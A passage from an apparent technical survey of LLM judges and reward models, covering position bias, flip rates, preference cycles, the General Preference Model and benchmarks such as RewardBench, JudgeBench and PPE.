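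The paper's comparison with other judges is less convincing. RightDiff averaged 81.1% over the two benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o at 79.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 72.6%. But the versions of these closed models date from August and June 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how RightDiff compares with the leading models of late 2026. Wang, Liu and colleagues also list an open 8-billion-parameter judge at 83.1% on RM-Bench, seven points above RightDiff. Their own method, which had already multiplied a verdict reward by a score for matching human reasons, reached 86.7% with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 83.6% for the same model trained on verdicts alone.

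Other work from late 2026 tries different ways to supervise the reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into reusable criteria that it can apply to pairs that have a preference label but no critique. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a judge can pick a winner by length or style and then fill in its criteria to match, so it also rewards the intermediate steps. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference critique and scores each critique on whether it is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict. This could give credit for a good reason that no annotator wrote down, but it depends on recognising a sound reason without a reference, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in the test with 49 critiques.

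### Models that can solve a problem but misjudge its answers

A model can also know enough to choose correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested 12 models on questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model answered the questions itself and also judged pairs of answers to them. The models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly. (The paper's more detailed results give a slightly wider range of averages, from 13.9% to 37.3%.)

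In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got this answer when it solved the problem alone. As a judge, it approved a response that gave (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and it marked the correct response as wrong.

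A model can guess an answer correctly, just as it can guess a verdict, and this may account for part of the measured gap. The GPQA science questions have four options each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 32% correctly, and if it guessed whenever it didn't know, about 70% of those correct answers were luck, so it is unsurprising that it then misjudged 44.5% of them. But it also misjudged 33.7% of the problems it had solved on MATH, where a lucky answer is much less likely, so the gap is not just an artefact of guessing.

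Showing the judge the correct answer raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's judging accuracy across the three subjects from 60.0% to 82.6%, and that of the 32-billion-parameter version from 66.7% to 94.5%.

*S2J* requires the judge to solve the problem before it compares the responses. The judge earns a reward of 0.5 for a correct verdict and another 0.5 for a correct solution. RM-R1 also solves reasoning problems first, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct.

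Creative writing and similar tasks have no correct solution to check, so a scalar reward model scores the judge's own answer and the two responses. The judge earns the second 0.5 if its answer scores closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one. For example, if the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one 1, the judge's answer must score above 2. The developers skip this part of the reward when the scalar model scores the rejected response higher.

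They compared the rewards on Preference Proxy Evaluations, using 20,000 training pairs. The last column gives the share of solved problems that the judge got wrong.

| Reward | Checkable answers | Human choices | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Solution only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

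Rewarding the solution alone made the judge worse on every measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they rewarded only the reasons. Their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. Good reasoning improves the verdict only if training also rewards the judge for basing its verdict on that reasoning.

The choice of training pairs also mattered. When Sun, Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, the share of solved but misjudged problems fell to 20.9%, about as low as with the full mixture. But accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 60.4% to 54.7%, and it rose above 60.4% only when they added the human preferences in HelpSteer3.

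## Verdicts that contradict each other

A judge's verdicts can also conflict with one another, and researchers can detect this without any preference labels. The simplest test is to swap the order of the two responses. If a judge prefers response A when A comes first but prefers B when B comes first, one of the verdicts must be wrong unless A and B are equally good. Verdicts can also conflict across three responses. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three.

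A pointwise model scores each response separately, so swapping the two responses can't change its verdict. Its verdicts also can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C.

A pairwise model has neither guarantee, because it computes a new answer for every input. Three responses give six ordered inputs with two possible verdicts each, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns of verdicts. Only eight give every pair the same winner in both orders. Six of those eight correspond to the six possible rankings and the other two are cycles, and nothing in the model's design favours the rankings.

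Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, attribute the effect of order to the architecture of language models. Token positions affect the output, as in PairRanker. Most language models also process each token using only the tokens before it, so the first response can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse.

### Measuring the effect of order

Let $a_1$ be a judge's accuracy when the preferred response comes first and $a_2$ its accuracy when that response comes second. One measure is the average, $(a_1 + a_2)/2$. A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.

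A judge that always picks the first response has $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$. Its average is 50%, but its strict score is 0% because it gets every pair wrong in one of the orders. A judge that tosses a coin each time also averages 50%, and its strict score is 25%. A judge that always picks whichever response comes first alphabetically would score about 50% on both measures. None of the three takes quality into account, and their averages are about the same even though their strict scores differ.

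Two further measures describe the effect of order without using labels. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs for which the judge picks the first response in both orders, and $f_2$ the share for which it picks the second in both. The flip rate is $f_1 + f_2$. Position bias, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define it, is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour the first response. If the judge must pick a winner, a pair with a consistent winner adds one such verdict out of two, so this share is

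$$f_1 + \frac{1 - f_1 - f_2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2},$$

and the position bias is $|f_1 - f_2|/2$. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the bias but add up in the flip rate, so a judge can have no position bias at all and still contradict itself often.

### Four judges of summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length so that length would have little effect on the comparisons. This gave six pairs per article, or 1,200 in all. Four judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries. The bias column in the table is calculated with the formula above.

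| Judge | Article placed | Picked first both times | Picked second both times | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.2% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
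| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.2% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |

When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b had almost no position bias, but its verdict changed on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Reporting only its bias would have made it look reliable.

The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when the article came after. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Describing a model as biased towards the first response therefore makes little sense without saying how the prompt was laid out.

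### Twenty-one judges of chatbot answers

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models released by early 2026 on the 2,391 human-labelled comparisons in MT-Bench. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. In a forced choice, a bias of 0.192 would mean a split of about 69 to 31 between the two positions. Seventeen of the models were below 0.06. Newer and larger models tended to have less bias, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) had more than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (0.013). The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in seven of the models, including these two, so their bias may be different when people run them in the usual way.

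The median flip rate for 16 of the judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers and are harder to judge. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths. All these rates are lower than most in the summary study, probably because same-length summaries of one article are harder to tell apart than answers from different chatbots.

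Running a judge again on the same input does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest bias of the 21 judges, but its test–retest reliability was 0.992, meaning that it almost always repeated its verdict on the same input.

### Judging mathematical proofs

Swap tests are especially informative when one response is certainly better. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, built 250 pairs of proofs written in Lean 4, a language in which a program can check every step. Each pair contains a correct proof and a wrong answer to the same olympiad-level problem. The wrong answers come in five kinds, with 50 pairs of each:

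- proofs with one small but fatal change;
- failed proofs with added comments that defend the faulty reasoning;
- Python programs in place of a proof;
- proofs with errors typical of language models, such as the use of the wrong assumption;
- long, sophisticated-looking proofs that do not work.

The benchmark's pairwise score counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The table also gives the average over the two orders for five of the 26 models.

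| Judge | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Average | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 64.2% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 44.4% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% | 45.8% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 52.4% | 9.4% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, comes close to the imaginary judge that always picks the first response. Its average accuracy is about what guessing would give, but its strict score is far worse. The choice of measure can also change which judge looks better. GPT-5.2 beats Selene, a model trained as a judge, by nine points on average accuracy but loses to it by almost five on the strict score.

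Tossing a coin scores 25% on the strict measure, and 17 of the 26 models did better, although Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most models perform at or below the random baseline. The judges also ran at a temperature of 1, so some of their verdicts would have changed even without a swap.

The strict rule also affects the comparison with pointwise scoring. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored each proof separately, it gave the correct one a higher score in 70.1% of pairs. When it read both proofs together, its accuracy was 59.8% under the strict rule but 77.4% on average. Counting equal scores as failures also lowers the pointwise result.

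The kind of error made a large difference. CompassJudger-14B, another trained judge, chose the correct response in both orders on every pair with a Python program, but on only 2% of pairs with a long wrong proof. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72% on the Python pairs and 60% on the proof pairs, although it had generated the benchmark's wrong answers.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the responses in the training data, so that training doesn't reward favouring one position overall. But when a judge can't distinguish the better response, training doesn't penalise it for choosing by position either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe the output of pairwise models as still "highly asymmetric" after shuffling. J1's stricter reward addresses this directly by requiring a correct verdict in both orders.

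Another remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average the results, which doubles the computation. To see what averaging does, it helps to have a model of the bias. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = s_i - s_j \pm b.$$

The sign is plus when response $i$ comes first and minus when it comes second, so a positive $b$ favours the first position. Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and $b = 1.5$. When the judge compares two responses whose scores differ by 1, it picks the better one with probability $\sigma(1 + 1.5) = 0.92$ if that response comes first, but only $\sigma(1 - 1.5) = 0.38$ if it comes second, so swapping the order changes which response it is more likely to pick. When it compares the best with the worst, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.62, so it is more likely to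 pick the best in either order. Under this model, the order changes which response is more likely to win only when the gap in scores is smaller than the bias.

The averages are 0.65 for neighbours and 0.80 for the best against the worst. The better response wins again, but the averages no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, odds of 0.65 to 0.35 for each neighbouring pair imply a probability of 0.78 for the best against the worst. Cai and colleagues show that this mismatch is general, though it is small in this example.

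Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the mismatch. For a neighbouring pair, the log-odds are 2.5 and −0.5. Their average is 1, the true gap, and half their difference is 1.5, the bias. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesJudge* that preference and bias are confounded when only one order is used, because a value of 2.5 could come from a large gap or a large bias. The method needs the judge's probabilities, or many repeated verdicts to estimate them, and it assumes that the bias is the same for every pair. It guarantees that the two orders agree but does not rule out cycles.

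When a judge gives only letters, the usual approach is to count a flip as a tie. This also takes two runs, and it discards information. In the example, the two neighbours would tie even though the judge's probabilities favour one of them. In the summary study, between 24% and 53% of pairs would become ties. The best response can also tie with the middle one, and the middle one with the worst, while the best still beats the worst. These results don't contradict each other, because each of the two smaller differences can be too small to produce a win while the difference between best and worst is large enough.

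Letting the judge declare a tie itself can be unreliable. When Zarei and colleagues added the answer "Equal" to the plain prompt and also counted pairs that received it in only one order as disagreements, total disagreement rose in six of the eight settings. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, so mentioning the option had changed its other verdicts.

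The option to answer "Equal" worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries and then compared them on four criteria, such as informativeness and fluency. The paper reports that this combination reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, but relative to a baseline that judged each criterion without the option or the analysis. That baseline had more disagreement than the plain prompt in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the plain prompt, the combination still reduced disagreement in seven settings, for example from 53% to 18% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. However, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and more than half the time they answered "Equal" in both. There were no human labels to show whether those summaries were equally good.

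Training on verdicts can also reduce order effects. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the human choices in Preference Proxy Evaluations. The model matched 60.1% of the choices when it saw each pair in a single order, but in a sample of 1,000 pairs it was right in both orders only 34.9% of the time. Training with GRPO raised the first figure to 62.5% and the second to 46.6%, so it mainly improved consistency.

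Their own method, ReflectRM, also trains the judge to compare two critiques of the same pair. To reach a verdict, the judge writes eight critiques and takes the one it generated with the most confidence as a standard. It then takes a vote among the critiques it prefers to this standard. This raised the two figures to 64.2% and 51.7%, with about twice the computation of an ordinary vote over eight critiques. With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, it was no better than GRPO on these pairs, at 44.3% compared with 44.6% when the verdict had to be right in both orders.

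### Why no score can represent a cycle

Suppose a score $r$ could represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Then

$$r(A) > r(B), \qquad r(B) > r(C), \qquad r(C) > r(A).$$

The first two inequalities give $r(A) > r(C)$, which contradicts the third. The argument does not depend on how the model produces its scores, so a larger network or more data would not help.

The Bradley–Terry loss has a definite response to such data. Call the three score differences $d_1 = r(A) - r(B)$, $d_2 = r(B) - r(C)$ and $d_3 = r(C) - r(A)$. They always add up to zero. Because the function $-\log\sigma(d)$ is convex, its average over the three is at least its value at their mean:

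$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} -\log\sigma(d_k) \;\ge\; -\log\sigma(0) = \log 2.$$

The loss reaches this minimum when all three scores are equal, so the best Bradley–Terry model gives each response in a pair a 50% probability of being preferred. If the scores differ, they can match at most two of the three labels.

A set of verdicts can contain a cycle even when the judge has no circular preference. Position bias alone produces one when a judge that always picks the first response sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Chance can also produce one. Three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that guesses will produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples. A convincing test therefore shows the judge each pair in both orders and collects enough verdicts to rule out chance.

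### Three consistent raters

Circular preferences can also arise when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people rank a quick, a cheap and a tasty recipe for lentil soup.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quick | Cheap | Tasty |
| Ben | Cheap | Tasty | Quick |
| Chloe | Tasty | Quick | Cheap |

Ana and Chloe prefer the quick recipe to the cheap one. Ana and Ben prefer the cheap recipe to the tasty one. Ben and Chloe prefer the tasty recipe to the quick one. The majority preference is a cycle, although no rater contradicts themselves. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

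A preference dataset can contain the same pattern, because different annotators usually label different pairs. If a randomly chosen rater labels each recipe pair, a model that predicts the majority choice is right two thirds of the time. A model that has to rank the recipes can follow the majority on only two of the three pairs, so its best accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{5}{9},$$

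or about 56%. The ranking model loses 11 points that better scores can't recover. A pairwise model could learn the cycle, though anyone who turned its verdicts into one reward per response would then have to break it.

### Responses as vectors

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang and colleagues propose the General Preference Model, which reads each response separately but can still represent cycles. In its simplest form, the model gives response $i$ two numbers, $p_i$ and $q_i$, instead of a single score. The log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

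$$s(i \succ j) = p_i q_j - q_i p_j.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign, so the verdict cannot depend on the order. If every $q$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $p_i - p_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point $(p_i, q_i)$. If all arrows have length 1 and $\alpha_i$ is the direction of arrow $i$, the formula becomes

$$s(i \succ j) = \sin(\alpha_j - \alpha_i).$$

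A response therefore beats every other response whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Suppose the arrows for A, B and C point at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each lies a third of a turn from the next, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each of these preferences has log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. In the Bradley–Terry case, all the arrows end on one horizontal line above the origin, so they span less than half a turn and the preferences cannot form a cycle.

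The full model adds up the results from several such pairs of numbers, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can represent any set of pairwise preferences if each response gets enough numbers. Their construction gives each response twice as many numbers as there are responses, while their experiments used at most eight per response. As with a scalar model, each response needs only one run of the language model, because the comparisons are simple arithmetic. The drawback is that the model never processes two responses together.

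To test the General Preference Model on cycles, the researchers used UltraFeedback's separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They built four datasets of this kind, with 216 to 363 instances each. The General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy on all four. A Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%, below the two thirds that any ranking can reach on a cycle.

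This shows that the model can learn cycles, as expected from the mathematics. It does not show that people's preferences are circular, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria. The training and test pairs were different but came from the same dataset, so the result also does not show how well the model predicts cycles on new prompts.

The best version of the model also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench scores each pair separately, so these gains probably come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the extra numbers or the way the model scales them.

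Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each model and had GPT-4-turbo compare their responses with its own. Policies trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer responses. After a correction for length, they did worse in ten of the 12.

### Which contradictions matter

In September 2026, Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argued that overall rates of contradiction say little about how good a judge is. Most contradictions occur on pairs that are almost equally good, and these have little effect on a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two texts differ in quality by $\Delta$, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

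$$\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

A flip is strong evidence of a fault when $\Delta$ is large, but only weak evidence when $\Delta$ is close to zero, because either verdict is then about equally likely. Flip rates and agreement rates give both kinds of pair the same weight.

They first illustrated this with simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs with a large gap, the less closely its ranking matched the true one.

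They then tested six small models as judges on two collections of school texts. Teachers had compared excerpts in the first collection by how easy they were for students to understand, and human raters had scored student essays in the second from 1 to 6. The researchers took 200 texts from each collection, showed the judges each pair in both orders, counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, and fitted a ranking to each judge's results. The table shows results for three of the six judges on the excerpts. "Close" and "far" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human ranking, and the last column is the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

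| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory verdicts on more than three quarters of the pairs, yet its ranking was almost as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. The two GPT models were about equally consistent overall, but the one that was more consistent on far pairs produced a clearly better ranking.

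Across 12 cases (six judges on two collections), consistency on far pairs correlated with ranking quality at 0.90. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on close pairs, and neither was statistically significant. The pattern for far pairs also appears within each collection.

In all 12 cases, the share of strict cycles rounded to 0.0%. This is partly because the method allows a cycle only when all three pairs keep the same winner after the swap. Zarei and colleagues applied a similar filter to their summaries, which left between 117 and 365 of 800 triples, and at most 1.7% of these were cycles. In Brocai and Becker's study, most violations of transitivity consisted of two ties and one clear winner. These made up between 4% and 29% of triples and were most common for the judges that flipped most often. Few cycles seem to remain once researchers deal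 with order effects, at least when a single judge applies a single criterion.

The study's twelve cases are too few to detect a moderate relationship, so the non-significant correlation of 0.56 does not mean that overall consistency is useless. All the judges were small, and both collections contain school texts instead of responses to prompts. Knowing which pairs are far apart also requires a human ranking, whereas an ordinary swap test needs no human judgement.

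Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs that flipped were hardly more similar than those that didn't, with an average similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868 on a scale where 1 means identical. This need not contradict the claim that flips occur mainly on close pairs, because they measured similarity of content rather than the gap in quality. The two laundry answers that differed only over the dryer, for example, were nearly identical in wording but very different in quality. The summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study were also all similar, which left little room for a difference between the two averages.

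A flip doesn't always mean that two responses are close in quality. In each FormalRewardBench pair, one proof is valid and the other answer is wrong, so the true gap is as large as it can be, yet even the best judge was right in both orders on only 60% of pairs. A judge may flip because there is little difference between the responses or because it failed to detect the difference. Brocai and Becker's argument applies only to the first case, and it concerns rankings of texts that vary widely in quality. When the aim is to choose between several good answers from the same model, most pairs are close, so a judge that is consistent only on the easy ones is of little help.

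## Measuring accuracy on preference pairs

A judge model can choose the same response regardless of the order in which the two are shown and still be wrong. Researchers measure its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with preference labels on pairs it did not see in training.

### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the verdict matches the label. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, write it as

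$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(y_c^{(i)},\, y_r^{(i)}\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the model prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$, and 0 otherwise. The same measure works for scalar and pairwise models. As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out, it also requires only preference labels, not the true quality of each response.

Guessing scores 50%, so a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Scores also have sampling error, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ for $N$ independent pairs and a true accuracy of $p$. This is about half a percentage point at 90% accuracy on 3,000 pairs, but 2.6 points at 60% accuracy on 350 pairs, so a three-point lead on such a small benchmark could easily be luck.

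### What the main benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Size | What makes a response the chosen one | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 pairs | Better answer, proper refusal or correct solution | 50% |
| RM-Bench (2024) | About 1,330 prompts, nine pairs each | Better content, whatever the style | 50% |
| JudgeBench (2024) | 350 pairs from GPT models, 270 from Claude models | Correct answer | 50%, or 25% if both orders must be right |
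| Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024), human part | 16,038 pairs | A user's vote | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable part | 2,555 prompts, five pairs each | Correct answer | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | The only good response of the four | 25% |

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has sections for chat (358 pairs), hard chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). Many of the chat pairs are lopsided, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo paired with one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. In hard chat, the rejected response often looks good but answers a slightly different question. In most safety pairs, the correct choice is a refusal, but in 250 the prompt only sounds dangerous and the reward model should prefer the helpful answer. The reasoning pairs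 match correct code with buggy code, or a human-written reference solution with a wrong one from a model.

The sections count equally toward the total, so one chat pair affects it about four times as much as an average reasoning pair. The original total also included some older preference datasets at half weight. The papers on RRM and RM-R1 leave these datasets out, so totals from different years are not always comparable.

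RM-Bench tests whether a model can tell substance from style. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. For example, the chosen response might advise keeping the wine-stained shirt out of the dryer, while the rejected one advises putting it in. Comparing every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one gives nine pairs.

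| | Rejected, concise | Rejected, detailed | Rejected, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that always picks the response with the more elaborate style scores 100% on easy pairs, where that response is the better one, and 0% on hard pairs, where it is the worse one. If the model guesses when the styles match, it averages 50% overall. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat guessing on the hard pairs.

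*JudgeBench* turns difficult existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. The questions come from LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026). The judge sees each pair in both orders, and *J1* counts the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right.

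*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its human part contains votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 models, and the accuracy score excludes ties. Each label is one person's vote, so disagreement between users limits the possible score. The best system in the 2024 tests, which combined several judges, matched 68.6% of the votes.

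For the checkable part, four models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, and programs marked them right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts on which a model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response from the same model. Length is a poor guide to correctness here. NaiveVerbosityModel, a dummy scorer that presumably prefers the longer response, scored 46% overall and only 31% on code.

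*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairs with sets of four responses, only one of which is good. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, which lowers the risk that a model saw them in training. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", mathematics, safety, and staying on topic.

A sixth section, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one should be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown would pass.

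Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they must rank the good response above three others instead of one. A model that was right on 90% of pairs and made independent errors would do this only $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of the time.

### How a ranking can reverse

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the ranking of two models reverses between benchmarks. On RewardBench, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.3% and RRM-32B scored 91.2%. On three of the five subjects in the part of PPE with checkable answers, the scalar model averaged 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing, while RRM-32B averaged 80.7%.

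| Test | Skywork scalar model | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3% | 82.2% | 91.2% |
| PPE, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 55.0% | 66.5% | 80.5% |
| PPE, mathematics (MATH) | 46.2% | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| PPE, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.7% | 57.9% | 67.4% |

Some of the gap may come from measurement. The RewardBench score is for version 0.2 of the Skywork model, while the table of PPE scores doesn't specify a version. Frick and colleagues tested a model of the same name and got 54%, 63% and 53% on these subjects, an average of 57%. RRM-32B would still be well ahead of that average.

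How the pairs were made probably matters more. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote the right solution and a model wrote the wrong one, so a reward model can score well by recognising which solution a person wrote. In PPE, the same model wrote both. The Skywork model scored 98.1% on RewardBench's reasoning section but 46.2% on PPE's mathematics, which is hard to explain if the model was checking the working in both.

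RRM-32B also trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, but RRM-7B did not and still scored 88.0% on the mathematics part of PPE. Both RRMs started from reasoning models and can work through a problem before choosing a response. The PPE comparison leaves out DirectJudge, which makes it harder to separate the effect of writing out the reasoning from the effect of the starting model.

Despite the reversal, scalar models don't always fail on such pairs. In *J1*'s comparison over all five subjects, the scalar model DeepSeek-BTRM-27B scored 66.7%, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative model of the same size, scored 59.8%.

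The Skywork model was also weak outside mathematics. It matched only 56.6% of PPE's human votes and came 14th of 19 on RMB, which has over 18,000 pairs labelled using GPT-4's scores. Its developers may have tuned it too closely to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this of some models, because scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own.

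### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy doesn't account for confidence. A model that gives the chosen response a 51% probability of winning gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, does distinguish them, and lower is better. If two models are each right on 75% of pairs, but one always assigns 75% probability to the response it picks and the other always assigns 99%, the first has a Brier score of 0.19 and the second, which is overconfident, has 0.25.

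Accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses. PPE's human votes are on responses by models from mid-2024 or earlier, and a newer policy may make mistakes that those models did not. Another problem is that training and selection favour responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Frick and colleagues saw this when they used reward models to pick the best of up to 32 programs. With many of the reward models, the picks got worse as the number of candidates grew. A fixed set of pairs does not test for this, though Frick and colleagues can update theirs with new votes.

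Finally, accuracy counts all errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that errors affect training in different ways and that some are not harmful. For example, misjudging a kind of response that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training.

### Whether a higher score gives a better policy

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questioned whether accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts how well a policy will perform. The test that takes the least compute is best-of-$N$ selection, in which a policy writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues ran it with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the score predicts performance at selection,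 although RewardBench 2's own task, choosing the best of four responses, is much the same as choosing the best of 16.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with five responses per prompt. Rankings on RMB correlated positively with the results, while rankings on RewardBench correlated poorly. RMB also includes lists in which the model must rank one response above all the others, and performance on these lists generally predicted the results better than performance on the pairs did.

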